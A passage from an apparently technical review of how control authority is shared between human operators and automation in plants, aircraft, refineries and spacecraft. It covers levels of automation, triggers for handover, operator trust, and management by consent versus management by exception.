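Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh studied the same trade-off in process control, where the operator usually has more time but the diagnosis is less certain. In their experiment, described in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, thirty computer science students ran a simulated central heating plant. They controlled the temperature of an apartment building by hand while watching for pipe faults. A leak required a repair crew, and a complete break required a shutdown.

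The computer's warnings sometimes confused the two. Depending on the group, they were right 100, 90 or 70 percent of the time. Each student worked in two modes. In the manual mode, the computer gave warnings and advice but acted only on command. In the adaptive mode, it could send the repair crew or shut down the plant by itself when it determined this was appropriate.

The students had far more accidents in the manual mode, including floods, pumps running dry and water reaching the apartments at the wrong temperature. The computer was also better at limiting water loss after severe faults, even when its warnings were unreliable. With small leaks, the students lost less water than the computer, especially when the warnings were reliable. The researchers concluded that people should stay in control where the aim is to avoid needless shutdowns.

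These results match the takeoff model fairly well, since speed matters most for a severe fault and judgement matters more for a small one. But the participants were students, and the researchers note that people who don't know the process well easily make mistakes in finding a fault. Trained operators would probably have come closer to matching the computer. Inagaki also cites a 2000 paper by the same three researchers, on trust and self-confidence in handling time-critical faults, as confirming that trading authority helps when time is short.

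The plant experiment led them to propose level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving the operator a chance to veto it. This avoids the delay of level 6 and the unexplained action of level 7. It suits emergencies in which the operator has no time to veto the action but will have to deal with the plant afterwards.

### Whether operators trust a computer that can overrule them

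Operators who distrust such a system may switch it off or work around it. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, analysed people's ratings of how much they trusted automation that could take authority when time was short. They modelled trust as changing with a lag, so that a bad experience keeps affecting later ratings. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, but also when it was right and the person disagreed with it.

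When the automation acted without letting anyone intervene, trust in it held up if it was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was only highly reliable. This is a problem for the case for trading authority, because no alert system on a real aircraft or plant is right every time. Itoh and colleagues concluded that the operator's awareness of the situation is important to making such automation acceptable.

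Inagaki adds the condition that the operator should have approved the emergency action beforehand. This brings the two positions closer together, since a person still makes the decision, but earlier and with time to think. The V1 rule already works this way. Experts compared stopping with going in every situation they could foresee, so that pilots would not have to do so at 150 knots. But approval in advance is weaker than approval at the time, because it covers only the situations that someone foresaw.

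### A ruptured tube in a nuclear plant

In a pressurised-water reactor, a broken steam-generator tube lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam circuit. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated part of the emergency procedure, in which someone has to shut off the flow in a pipe by commanding a valve to close, operating it and checking its position. Inagaki reports that they compared three levels of automation by running the simulation many times under different assumptions about how reliable the people and equipment were.

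| Level | The operator's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Approves the action first | Best on neither measure |
| 6 | Has a limited time to veto it | Shortest expected time to finish |
| 7 | Learns of it afterwards | Lowest mental workload |

Level 6 beat level 5 because at level 6 the computer does not have to wait for permission. Its advantage over level 7 is more surprising. A possible explanation is that stopping a mistaken action takes the operator less time than undoing it.

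The workload result is less informative because the researchers calculated workload from a theory of how tasks compete for a person's attention, so an operator with less to do naturally scores lower. The simulation also could not test the main objections to level 7, which are that operators may lose track of the plant or be startled by a valve that moves by itself. Even so, the two results show that designers must identify what is scarce before they can say which level is best. A crew with time to spare but too much to do may need a different level from a crew that must stop a leak quickly.

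### The contrary advice for air traffic control

In late 1994 the US National Research Council set up a panel to study air traffic control automation. Christopher Wickens, who worked on the study, summarises its advice in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. The panel favoured high levels of reliable automation for gathering and combining information. For risky decisions, such as choosing a manoeuvre in heavy traffic, it recommended only intermediate levels. It accepted high levels for carrying out an action as long as a person had taken part in the decision, because otherwise nobody would be left to catch a bad decision.

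The panel was more open to automating low-risk decisions, and saw little danger in letting a computer decide when to pass an aircraft from one controller to the next.

The panel was concerned about the out-of-the-loop problem, in which controllers who no longer make decisions take longer to step in. The automation was also meant to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, so controllers would have less time to respond to a failure even though they needed more. Wickens cites a 1996 study by Beringer in which well-trained private pilots sometimes took 30 to 40 seconds to notice and diagnose a serious failure in an automated aircraft. The panel expected much the same problem if pilots chose their own routes, which suggests that controllers respond more slowly when they stop making the decisions, whether automation or pilots take over.

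The panel and Inagaki therefore disagree about decisions that are both risky and urgent. The panel treated risk as a reason to leave the decision to a person, while Inagaki thinks urgency can be a reason to give it to the computer. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the jobs. Controllers stay good at making decisions by making them all day. Engine failures close to V1 are so rare that pilots practise them almost entirely in simulators, so pilots lose very little experience if the computer decides in that one second. The panel's advice is the better guide for routine decisions, and Inagaki's is better for rare ones that last a few seconds.

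Keeping a person in charge also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Wickens describes an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which several pilots had the final say but followed a computer's diagnosis of an aircraft fault, even though evidence in plain view contradicted it.

### What the models assume

The case for giving a computer authority depends on how well it reads the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan work this out for cars, comparing a computer that warns the driver with one that brakes by itself:

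chance that braking works = chance of seeing the danger × chance of seeing that the driver is not responding

For a warning, one multiplies the result by the chance that the driver reacts properly. With illustrative chances of 95, 98 and 80 percent, automatic braking prevents 93 percent of the accidents and a warning prevents 74 percent. The computer is equally likely to misjudge a safe road in either case, but a false warning is mostly a nuisance, while false emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Whether the computer should warn or act therefore depends on how much harm a mistaken action does.

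The takeoff model also treats V1 as known, although it depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. A computer given the wrong weight would apply the wrong V1. The V1 rule also does not suit every emergency. Inagaki gives the example of an engine fire that the crew cannot put out soon after takeoff, which may end worse than running off the runway at V1 or above. A burst tyre or a bird strike can also look like an engine failure. In such cases, a person's ability to depart from the rule may matter more than the seconds saved by following it.

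In *Markov Decision Process Framework for Flight Safety Assessment and Management* (2017), Balachandran and Atkins mapped combinations of speed and runway position in which an aircraft that loses an engine can neither stop nor take off safely. They propose monitoring acceleration and keeping the aircraft out of that zone, which means acting before any engine has failed.

They also include a penalty for the switch itself, which Inagaki's comparison leaves out. At each moment, their system either leaves control where it is or switches it. It loses points for entering a dangerous state, for taking control from the pilot without need and for keeping control after the pilot has asked for it back. A larger penalty for taking control without need makes the computer slower to step in, so whoever sets the penalties largely decides who has authority. Their takeoff model assumes that the sensors work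 and that the crew's condition does not change, so we can learn little from it about a pilot who freezes.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the pilot is equally likely to hesitate whatever the computer is allowed to do. A driving experiment suggests otherwise. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, had 20 students use a simulated car that normally kept its distance from the one in front but could not brake hard enough in an emergency. Without braking alerts, the students took an average of 1.62 seconds to respond to a sudden stop. After a series of correct alerts, they took 1.29 seconds. When an expected alert then failed to come, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had any alerts.

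Pilots might likewise hesitate more once they expect a computer to handle the last moments before V1. In the worked example, if the computer's presence raised hesitation near V1 from 3 to 6 percent, that would be enough to shift the final say from the pilot to the computer. A designer who measures hesitation should therefore do so both with and without the automation, and include some trials in which the automation fails to act.

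## Deciding what triggers a change of control

A computer with permission to take over a function still needs a rule for when to do it. Inagaki sorts these triggers into three kinds, and a designer can write each as an if-then rule. In these illustrative examples, an operator is controlling the level in a tank by hand:

- Critical event: if the feed pump trips, then the computer takes over the level.
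- Measurement of the operator: if the operator misses two alarms in five minutes, then the computer takes over the level.
- Model of the operator: if the model predicts that alarms will fill more than 70 percent of the operator's time in the next ten minutes, then the computer takes over the level.

Each rule also needs a matching rule for returning to the previous level of control. The computer's uncertainty about its own decisions can also trigger a change, but that depends on how it estimates and displays the uncertainty.

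### Critical events

The designer lists events that are likely to overload the operator or that need a very fast response, and the system watches for them. When one occurs, the computer either acts without approval ("emergency logic") or prepares the action and waits for approval ("executive logic"). In a milder version, the computer takes over minor display work so that the operator can concentrate on what matters most. The US Navy's Aegis combat system offers a similar choice between a manual mode, a mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond.

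Event-based triggers are the easiest to build, because a tripped pump is much easier to detect than an overloaded person. Operators can also learn the list of events. But an event is only a rough guide to workload, since a pump trip that is routine for one operator may overwhelm another. An event missing from the list triggers nothing, and Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, doubt that designers could foresee most of the conditions that affect a pilot.

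A trigger can also stay on for far longer than the designer intended. If the Toledo refinery had treated more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a critical event, the trigger would probably have activated early and stayed on for hours. Automated help meant for a short peak would have become the normal arrangement, with the operators out of the loop.

### Measurements of the operator

The designer can choose a measure of the operator, such as response time, errors or heart rate, and set an acceptable range for it. When the measure leaves that range, the system moves work between the operator and the automation. Rouse proposed in 1977 that the system should aim to keep workload near an optimum, so it should also return work to an operator who has too little to do.

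Performance is often the simplest thing to measure. In a NASA experiment by Montgomery, participants controlled a fictional process while monitoring two other tasks, and automation could take over one of these when their performance became unacceptable. But help then arrives only after performance has fallen. A low score can also be misleading, because busy operators may deliberately neglect a minor task to protect an important one. Scallen and colleagues add that nobody can specify in advance what efficient flying looks like in every unusual situation. They recommend combining the pilot's performance and physical state with information about the aircraft.

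Physiological measures are attractive for supervisory control because heart rate and pupil size change continuously, while a person watching a steady plant may go an hour with almost no actions for a computer to score. But these measures also change for reasons unrelated to workload, and some operators will dislike having a computer monitor their bodies. People also differ, so a threshold set for the average operator will trigger too early for someone with attention to spare and too late for someone already at the limit.

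In a research letter for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins give poor task performance and high workload as examples of triggers for a change of control. The letter is not regulatory guidance.

### Models of the operator

A model can trigger help before performance falls. Some models compare the operator's actions with known procedures and treat an action that fits none of them as a possible error. Others predict which tasks will interfere with each other. For example, two spoken tasks usually interfere more than a spoken task and a spatial one.

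Walden and Rouse (1978) treated a pilot's monitoring as a queue in which events wait for one person to deal with them. In the simplest queue model, events arrive at random and the time needed to handle each one varies around an average:

busy share = arrival rate × average handling time

average wait = average handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Suppose again that one operator needs ten seconds per alarm. At 42 alarms every ten minutes, the operator is busy 70 percent of the time and an alarm waits 23 seconds on average. At Toledo's average of 52, the operator is busy 87 percent of the time and the average wait is 65 seconds. The wait nearly triples when the number of alarms rises by about a quarter, so calling for help at 70 percent would bring it before the waits grew long.

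The prediction's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. Real alarms tend to arrive in bursts, so this simple formula would be least accurate in a serious upset. An early sign of strain can be a useful alternative to a full model. Inagaki cites Kaber and Riley (1999), who triggered help on a main task when performance on a secondary task began to decline.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects papers from a US Navy research programme on these questions. One, by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, mentions Corso's proposal to measure people while developing the system and to use critical events as the triggers in service. This seems well suited to process plants, because operators can wear sensors for a few simulator sessions and then learn a short list of triggering events.

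### Changes started by the person or by the system

Most experiments on who should start a change of control use a set of computer tasks loosely based on flying. Participants keep a drifting cursor on a target, pump fuel between tanks, and watch lights and gauges. The computer can usually take over one of these tasks, often the cursor task.

This kind of help frees attention. Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) found in *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation* that participants managed resources better and monitored more accurately, but more slowly, when the computer did the tracking. Participants reported less workload but grew just as tired.

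Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) compared fully manual work, automatic tracking, and a condition in which participants chose when to automate the tracking. According to Inagaki, participants managed resources most efficiently when they had the choice. However, Harris, Goernert, Hancock and Arthur (1994) found that changes started by the computer could work better when workload rose suddenly or unexpectedly.

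Harris, Hancock and Arthur's 1993 fatigue experiment is weaker evidence than later citations suggest. Eight students worked for 100 minutes, including two 20-minute periods in which they could automate the tracking by pressing a button. Average use of the automation fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 in the second, while the average fuel error rose from 522 to 1,178 gallons. Students with large fuel errors used automation more than the others in the first period but rarely in the second. But use varied so much between students that the overall fall was not statistically significant.

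Hilburn and colleagues compared participant-started and computer-started changes more carefully. Participants did four 20-minute sessions and controlled the automation in two. In the other two, the computer switched the tracking at times another participant had chosen, so both conditions had the same number and timing of switches. Participants got a warning before each change the computer started. Overall performance suffered slightly in both conditions, but less when participants were in control. The analysis was preliminary, and the paper gives no sample size for this experiment.

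Later research has not settled the matter. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies, including six about cars and five about aerospace. Performance tended to be better when the system changed the level of automation, at least in normal conditions, but awareness and trust tended to be higher when the person did. Findings on workload conflicted. Operators who controlled the level of automation changed it as little as possible, so they learned less about what the automation could do.

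A reasonable compromise is to let the operator ask for help at any time and have the system offer it when workload rises. The system would start a change by itself only for a few critical events that leave no time to ask. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes a related arrangement in which person and computer each suggest changes for the other to approve. Offers also add work for an overloaded operator, who has to read and answer them.

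### Trust and self-confidence

When operators initiate a change of control, their decision depends partly on their beliefs about the automation and themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments on this with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run the controllers automatically or by hand, and rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

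A fault affected trust over several later trials. In the second experiment, a statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults. The percentages are very high for human behaviour, perhaps partly because the model was a time series, which can predict well when people carry on as before.

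Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found the same general pattern in a warehouse task, where people used automation more when they trusted it more and themselves less. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second experiment with four levels of difficulty, use differed only between the easiest and the hardest. In a third, people's perceived workload influenced their use.

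An operator may keep control for too long out of overconfidence, or avoid a repaired controller because it failed the week before. An assessor can look for both problems in the plant's records. For example, a controller left in manual long after its repair is an obvious sign that operators are avoiding it.

### Brief returns to manual control

A trigger can also return work to people to keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua, Molloy and Hilburn tested this in a paper in Morrison's collection, and the first three published further work on it in 1996. In an earlier experiment, people detected over 75 percent of simulated engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but about 32 percent when automation did the monitoring and they only had to catch what it missed.

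In the new experiment, 18 people who were not pilots worked for 90 minutes. One group had automatic engine monitoring throughout. In a second group, everyone took over the monitoring for ten minutes after the first 40 minutes. In a third, only people who had been missing too many malfunctions had to take over. Before the manual period, participants detected about 35 percent of malfunctions on average. Afterwards, the two groups with manual periods detected about 62 percent, while the group with constant automation stayed much lower. The gain faded with time, but in a separate experiment a second manual period could renew it. Experienced pilots also benefited, though they started from a higher level.

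The rule for the second group was little more than a timer that returned the task to the person for ten minutes after 40 minutes of automation. It worked about as well as measuring each person, although 18 people in three groups are too few to rule out a modest difference. This is encouraging for plants because a timer is easy to build and lets operators know when to expect a handover. But a manual period carries its own risk of error, so it should come at a quiet time and involve a function that leaves room to correct mistakes.

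How well a handover works also depends on which function is transferred. In 2005, David Kaber and colleagues had 40 people run a simulated air traffic control task in which automation came on when a secondary task showed that their workload was high. People adapted better when the automation helped with gathering information or carrying out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions. Taking back a decision is probably much more work than taking back an action, because the person also has to reconstruct the reasoning behind the decision.

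### Rapid switching

A trigger based on workload can make control switch back and forth. High workload turns the automation on, which lowers the workload, so the system hands the task back to the operator. Taking over again requires effort, so workload rises and the automation comes back on. Scallen and colleagues warn that this cycle could continue until the pilot turned the system off.

Six pilots did the standard set of tasks while the tracking alternated between automatic and manual every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Tracking was most accurate with 15-second cycles and significantly worse with 60-second ones, although the researchers had expected the shortest cycles to be the most disruptive. The pilots reported somewhat more effort and time pressure with the short cycles, though these differences fell just short of significance, and they found the switching moderately distracting.

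The paper's abstract still concludes that excessively short cycles harm performance, and Inagaki repeats this. The tracking results don't support that conclusion, but they don't show rapid switching is harmless either. Manual periods were as long as automatic ones, so pilots on short cycles never had to track by hand for long. In the first 15 seconds after each takeover, cycle length made no difference to tracking. The switches also followed a fixed schedule, whereas a badly designed trigger could switch control at any moment.

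Hilburn and colleagues offer more direct evidence of harm. Their participants switched between three and ten times per session, and those who switched more performed worse. Some may have switched more because they were already struggling, so switching may not have caused the worse performance.

The remedy is to use separate thresholds for turning the automation on and off, and to set a minimum dwell time, a period after each change during which the trigger cannot cause another. Scallen and colleagues proposed such a minimum after their experiment.

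Suppose a workload score runs from 0 to 100 and the system reads it every minute. Automation lowers the score by 20 points, and taking back control raises it by 10 points for the first minute. The automation turns on when the score is above 70. It turns off below 70 if the system uses one threshold, or below 45 if it uses two.

| Minute | Workload under steady manual control | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and a two-minute dwell |
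|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 75 | 75, turns on | 75, turns on | 75, turns on |
| 2 | 75 | 55, turns off | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 74 | 84, turns on | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 72 | 52, turns off | 52 | 52 |
| 5 | 68 | 78, turns on | 48 | 48 |
| 6 | 64 | 44, turns off | 44, turns off | 44, turns off |
| 7 | 64 | 74, turns on | 74, turns on | 74, dwell prevents a change |
| 8 | 62 | 42, turns off | 42, turns off | 62 |

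The number of changes falls from eight to four to two. With one threshold, control keeps switching even after the underlying workload has dropped below 70, because of the effort of taking over.

To avoid an immediate reversal, the gap between the thresholds should be at least as large as the relief that automation gives:

"on" threshold − "off" threshold ≥ drop in workload from automation

The gap of 25 satisfies this rule but does not cover the extra 10 points of takeover effort, so the dwell time is still needed. A gap of 30 would cover both but would keep the operator out of the loop for longer. A critical event or the operator's own command should override the dwell time, because two minutes is a long time to wait for help in an emergency.

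### A cockpit aid that reads brain signals

In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a recent version of the measurement approach with a system that guides pilots through preflight checks. The system changes how it presents the instructions but leaves the checks to the pilot, so a badly timed change is less serious than an unexpected transfer of control.

A sensor on the forehead uses near-infrared light to estimate changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software uses the readings to classify the load on working memory, attention and perception as too low, optimal or too high. A language model receives the last ten seconds of these results, along with the pilot's current task and where the pilot is looking. It chooses between text, sound and visual cues, following 28 strategies that the researchers wrote. For example, the system mainly shows a few essential visual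 cues when the pilot is overloaded, and adds detail when the pilot has too little to do.

Eight licensed pilots completed nine procedures in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter under three conditions: a checklist with error alerts, added guidance in a randomly chosen form, and the adaptive guidance. Some brain data from two pilots were unusable.

| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with the checklist | Adaptive guidance compared with random guidance |
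|---|---|---|
| Optimal working-memory load | More often | More often |
| Optimal attention load | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Optimal perception load | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The pilots made about a third fewer errors with the checklist than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made the pilots complacent. Since random guidance led to a similar number of errors, the extra prompts themselves may be the problem, however well the system times or chooses them.

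The improvement in working memory also calls for some caution because the same brain-signal classifier both adjusted the guidance and measured the result. The test therefore shows mainly that the system could change the classifier's output. Keeping a pilot's workload score in the optimal range does not necessarily make the pilot better at the job, and the pilots in this trial made more mistakes.

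## Dividing a procedure between operator and system

AdaptiveCoPilot left every preflight check to the pilots. Many plant procedures include both steps a computer could carry out and steps only a person can do, such as closing a valve that has no motor. The designer can decide in advance who does each step, or write the procedure so that either party can do most steps and let the operator choose when running it.

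Refineries have often had a cruder arrangement. In *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) describe more than five that they observed, where optimising software ran a unit close to its most profitable limits and operators could only switch the software on or off. When something broke, they switched it off and then had to run the whole unit from a state that left little room for error.

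The simpler controllers that stayed on could make a problem worse. In a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, a controller raises the temperature by adding hot catalyst. In one case a blower failed and the unit lost half its air. The temperature dropped, and adding catalyst without enough air would have lowered it further. The plant's official procedure was for the operator to enter an abnormally low target temperature so that the controller would not add more catalyst.

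### Three settings for each step

Honeywell's Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System (AEGIS) was an attempt in the late 1990s at something more flexible. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, describe the part that chooses goals, plans and acts. Engineers write each procedure as a tree, with the overall task at the top, smaller procedures below it and single actions at the ends. Three settings then govern who does what:

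- Responsibility determines which party carries out a step. AEGIS normally leaves the operator's steps alone, although it may watch for their results.
- Authorisation determines whether AEGIS can do its own steps without asking. Engineers may authorise some in advance, such as well-tested ones that are urgent, but most wait for approval.
- Hierarchy is the level of the tree at which someone makes these choices. An operator can take over a whole procedure or a single valve movement.

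AEGIS acts only when it has both responsibility and authorisation. If it has only responsibility, it displays an "OK?" icon and waits. This behaviour corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. The icon also appears at every higher level of the tree, so an operator viewing only the overall task can still see that something is waiting.

People have to do some steps themselves. AEGIS has to send field staff a request to move any valve that lacks an automatic controller, and plant engineers can bar it from taking other actions.

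### A failed pump

Musliner and Krebsbach describe an example procedure for a failed pump. The procedure calls smaller procedures to notify staff, start a backup pump and adjust the valves. The division of work below is illustrative.

| Smaller procedure | Who has responsibility | Authorised in advance? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected staff | AEGIS | Yes | Messages go out at once |
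| Start the backup pump | AEGIS | No | An "OK?" icon appears, and the pump starts once the operator approves |
| Adjust the valves | The operator, who has taken this over | Only if the operator is late | The operator moves the valves while AEGIS monitors the flow and the clock |

The operator might take over the valves because one of them tends to stick. But the later steps were planned for a particular time, and may be wrong if the valves move much later. When a step runs late, AEGIS can remind the operator, take back control of the step if authorised, or switch to a different plan, such as cutting the feed.

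Suppose the flow must recover by minute 10, and setting the valves takes AEGIS two minutes and the operator three. AEGIS then has to step in by minute 8. A reminder after minute 5 is nearly useless, because the operator could not finish before AEGIS took over. For any step that the system may take back, an assessor can ask how long the system and the operator each need. The "OK?" icon also needs a time limit, in case nobody answers it.

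### Keeping track of completed steps

All this depends on AEGIS tracking which steps people have finished. In *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2005) explain that an operator who took over a step had to mark it as a success or a failure. After a success, the procedure continued, but AEGIS did not count the goal as achieved until it had independent confirmation. After a failure, AEGIS tried another method if it had one.

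Operators strongly resisted this extra work and often did not do it. Sensors could not always supply the missing information, partly because refineries had removed many of them to save on maintenance. Some readings also came too late. After someone closed a valve by hand, the temperature might take 20 minutes to show the effect, too long to delay the next step. In the pump example, AEGIS could then treat a finished step as overdue and move valves that the operator had already set. Automatically reclaiming a step from the operator is therefore safest where a sensor quickly confirms the result or where repeating the step is harmless.

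People need the same record. At Toledo, the evening operators could have learned from a shared list of completed steps that the day shift had closed the valve, if someone had marked that step as done.

AEGIS also had no complete plan to show anyone. It chose the method for each goal only when it reached that goal and had the latest information about the plant. This makes sense during an upset, but an operator approving the first step could not see what the later ones would be. Krebsbach and Musliner added outlines that displayed the structure of each procedure once AEGIS had selected it. The outlines did not satisfy trainers, who wanted a procedure they could print, or the workplace safety regulator OSHA, which could not approve plans that did not exist yet. The same objection would apply to a language model that composed a procedure on the spot.

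The printed procedures had serious faults. Some procedures that took 12 hours listed only a few general steps, and operators disagreed about how to do them. Krebsbach and Musliner also repeatedly saw operators depart from the written instructions. For example, a procedure might call for closing a valve gradually over half an hour, but an operator would close it in two large movements a few minutes apart. This could upset the process for hours without the operator ever learning why. Slow, tedious steps like this are good candidates for the computer to perform.

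The system can also do the calculations in a procedure. In the standard response to a loss of air in the cracker, operators cut out two of the feeds entirely so that they can concentrate on the main one. Experienced operators keep some of the heavier feed, which is still safe and loses less production. A more elaborate AEGIS procedure calculates how much oxygen the unit has lost, how much of it can be replaced with pure oxygen, and how far to cut each feed given the carbon that the remaining air can burn. The operator can then make the changes or leave them to AEGIS.

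The prototype handled a variety of faults in a cracker's air supply on a high-fidelity simulator built for training plant staff. Musliner and Krebsbach judged that it had less knowledge than even a novice control-room operator. In 1999 they were working on limited field tests in real refineries. AI specialists wrote procedures for the tests, so plant staff worried about who would keep the procedures up to date. The 2003 and 2005 papers give no results from those tests. AEGIS demonstrated that engineers can divide a refinery procedure this way, but its developers reported no comparison of operators working with and without it.

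### Changing the division in spacecraft systems

*Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (Schreckenghost, 1999) describes software that controlled the equipment that renewed a crew's air during the third phase of NASA's Lunar/Mars Life Support Test Program. Users could switch a task between manual and automatic while the software was running. They intervened because of new or uncontrollable events, missing instruments, safety, or a preference for doing the task differently.

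The last two matter for design because they can arise even when the automation is working perfectly. Schreckenghost's team also kept the monitoring software separate from the control software, so warnings continued after a person took over. Users could take a sensor out of the control loop for calibration without giving up automatic control altogether. These lessons come from one test, with no data on how often people intervened or whether it helped.

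A later NASA project applied the idea to written procedures for the International Space Station. *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes software that lets users set each step to manual, automated or consent. With consent, the software acts after a person approves. A step without its own setting takes the setting of the procedure above it. Inheriting settings saves work, but someone who sets a whole procedure to automated may automate a step they never considered. Procedure writers can guard against this by marking a step as manual only.

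Users could change the settings only before the procedure began, whereas AEGIS allowed changes during it. If a user refused consent for a step, the software stopped the procedure and exited. The user then lost help with the rest of the steps, which may discourage people from refusing.

Writing the steps for a computer also exposed gaps in the original procedures. Some steps have to be done in a fixed order for physical reasons, such as closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve, while others are listed in a particular order only because it is easier to learn. The procedures did not distinguish between the two, and flight controllers learned the difference in training.

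Schreckenghost and colleagues tried a procedure for a tripped power switch on a detailed simulation of the station, first with all sixteen steps manual and then with eight automated. Both runs worked. The second seemed faster because nobody had to search the displays for readings, but the team calls this evidence anecdotal.

Flexibility also makes testing harder. If each of those eight steps could take any of the three settings, the procedure would have 3⁸, or 6,561, possible divisions. That is too many to rehearse, so an assessor might reasonably ask for a short list of approved combinations.

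### Approving a proposal or vetoing it

A consent setting is an example of management by consent, or level 5. Under management by exception, or level 6, the automation goes ahead unless the person stops it. For *Automation management strategies* (2000), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots about the two approaches. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not very critical. Ligda, Johnson and other NASA researchers found something similar when they debriefed pilots after an experiment on automated traffic control. The pilots were comfortable reviewing and changing the computer's solutions to traffic conflicts, but less comfortable with a system that nobody reviewed.

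Consent protects against a bad proposal only if the operator notices that it is bad. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot reject a proposed action or intervene. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

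*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier paper on this work, divides the conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, for example an order to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect. Pilots were worse at catching implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

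*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent when the pilot changes the runway. This is sensible if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the pilot to meet the restrictions. The pilot got the runway they asked for, so they have no obvious reason to check the altitudes. They would be more likely to notice the deletion if the prompt listed everything about to change instead of just asking "OK?".

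But the screen must also make the information easy to read. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation behind these studies, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as one might expect, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrust a system use it less and so are less able to predict what it will do. Telling operators to be more suspicious may therefore not help.

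Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the computer should load an instruction automatically before the pilot approves it. Olson reports that pilots whose instructions loaded automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to catch the order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), however, airline pilots in a simulator caught more bad instructions with automatic loading than when they programmed the computer by hand, although the sample was small.

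The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. The errors in Hahn and Hansman's study concerned the route, such as a path through bad weather or towards the wrong destination. A pilot who is not busy typing has more attention for the route as a whole, but typing in an altitude may prompt the pilot to compare it with the current one. This suggests automating the data entry while requiring the operator to check the few values that matter most.

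### What consent is worth

How much a designer gains by requiring approval depends on how well operators review proposals. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them flawed, and that operators finish reviewing 80 percent within the time allowed for a veto. If operators are no slower with flawed proposals than with good ones, the other 200 will include about 2 flawed ones. Under management by exception, the system goes ahead with all 200, while under management by consent it waits for approval.

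| Share of flaws that operators catch | Flawed actions under consent | Flawed actions under exception | Good actions that consent delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 | 4 | 198 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 8 | 198 |

With careful reviewers, requiring consent prevents 1.5 flawed actions and makes 198 actions late. That trade is well worth making if a flawed action could wreck the plant and lateness does little harm. With poor reviewers, the same delay prevents only 0.5 flawed actions. Real operation may be closer to the second row than an experiment suggests. Olson and Sarter's pilots met a conflict in every descent, but an operator who has approved hundreds of good proposals in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one.

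The difficulty with management by exception is knowing when to step in. An operator who intervenes early may interrupt something that would have turned out well, while one who waits may have too little time to correct a problem. Dekker and Woods call this a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers who had learned the rules of a proposed system that would give aircraft more freedom in their flight paths.

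### Delegating a named plan

Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback and partly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. Having the operator choose the plan is one way to make the automation more predictable. In the "playbook" approach, which Christopher Miller developed with Raja Parasuraman and others, an operator calls for a named plan, much as a sports team calls a play, and can then change parts of it. The operator and the system share the standard version of each plan, so the operator only has to specify what is different this time.

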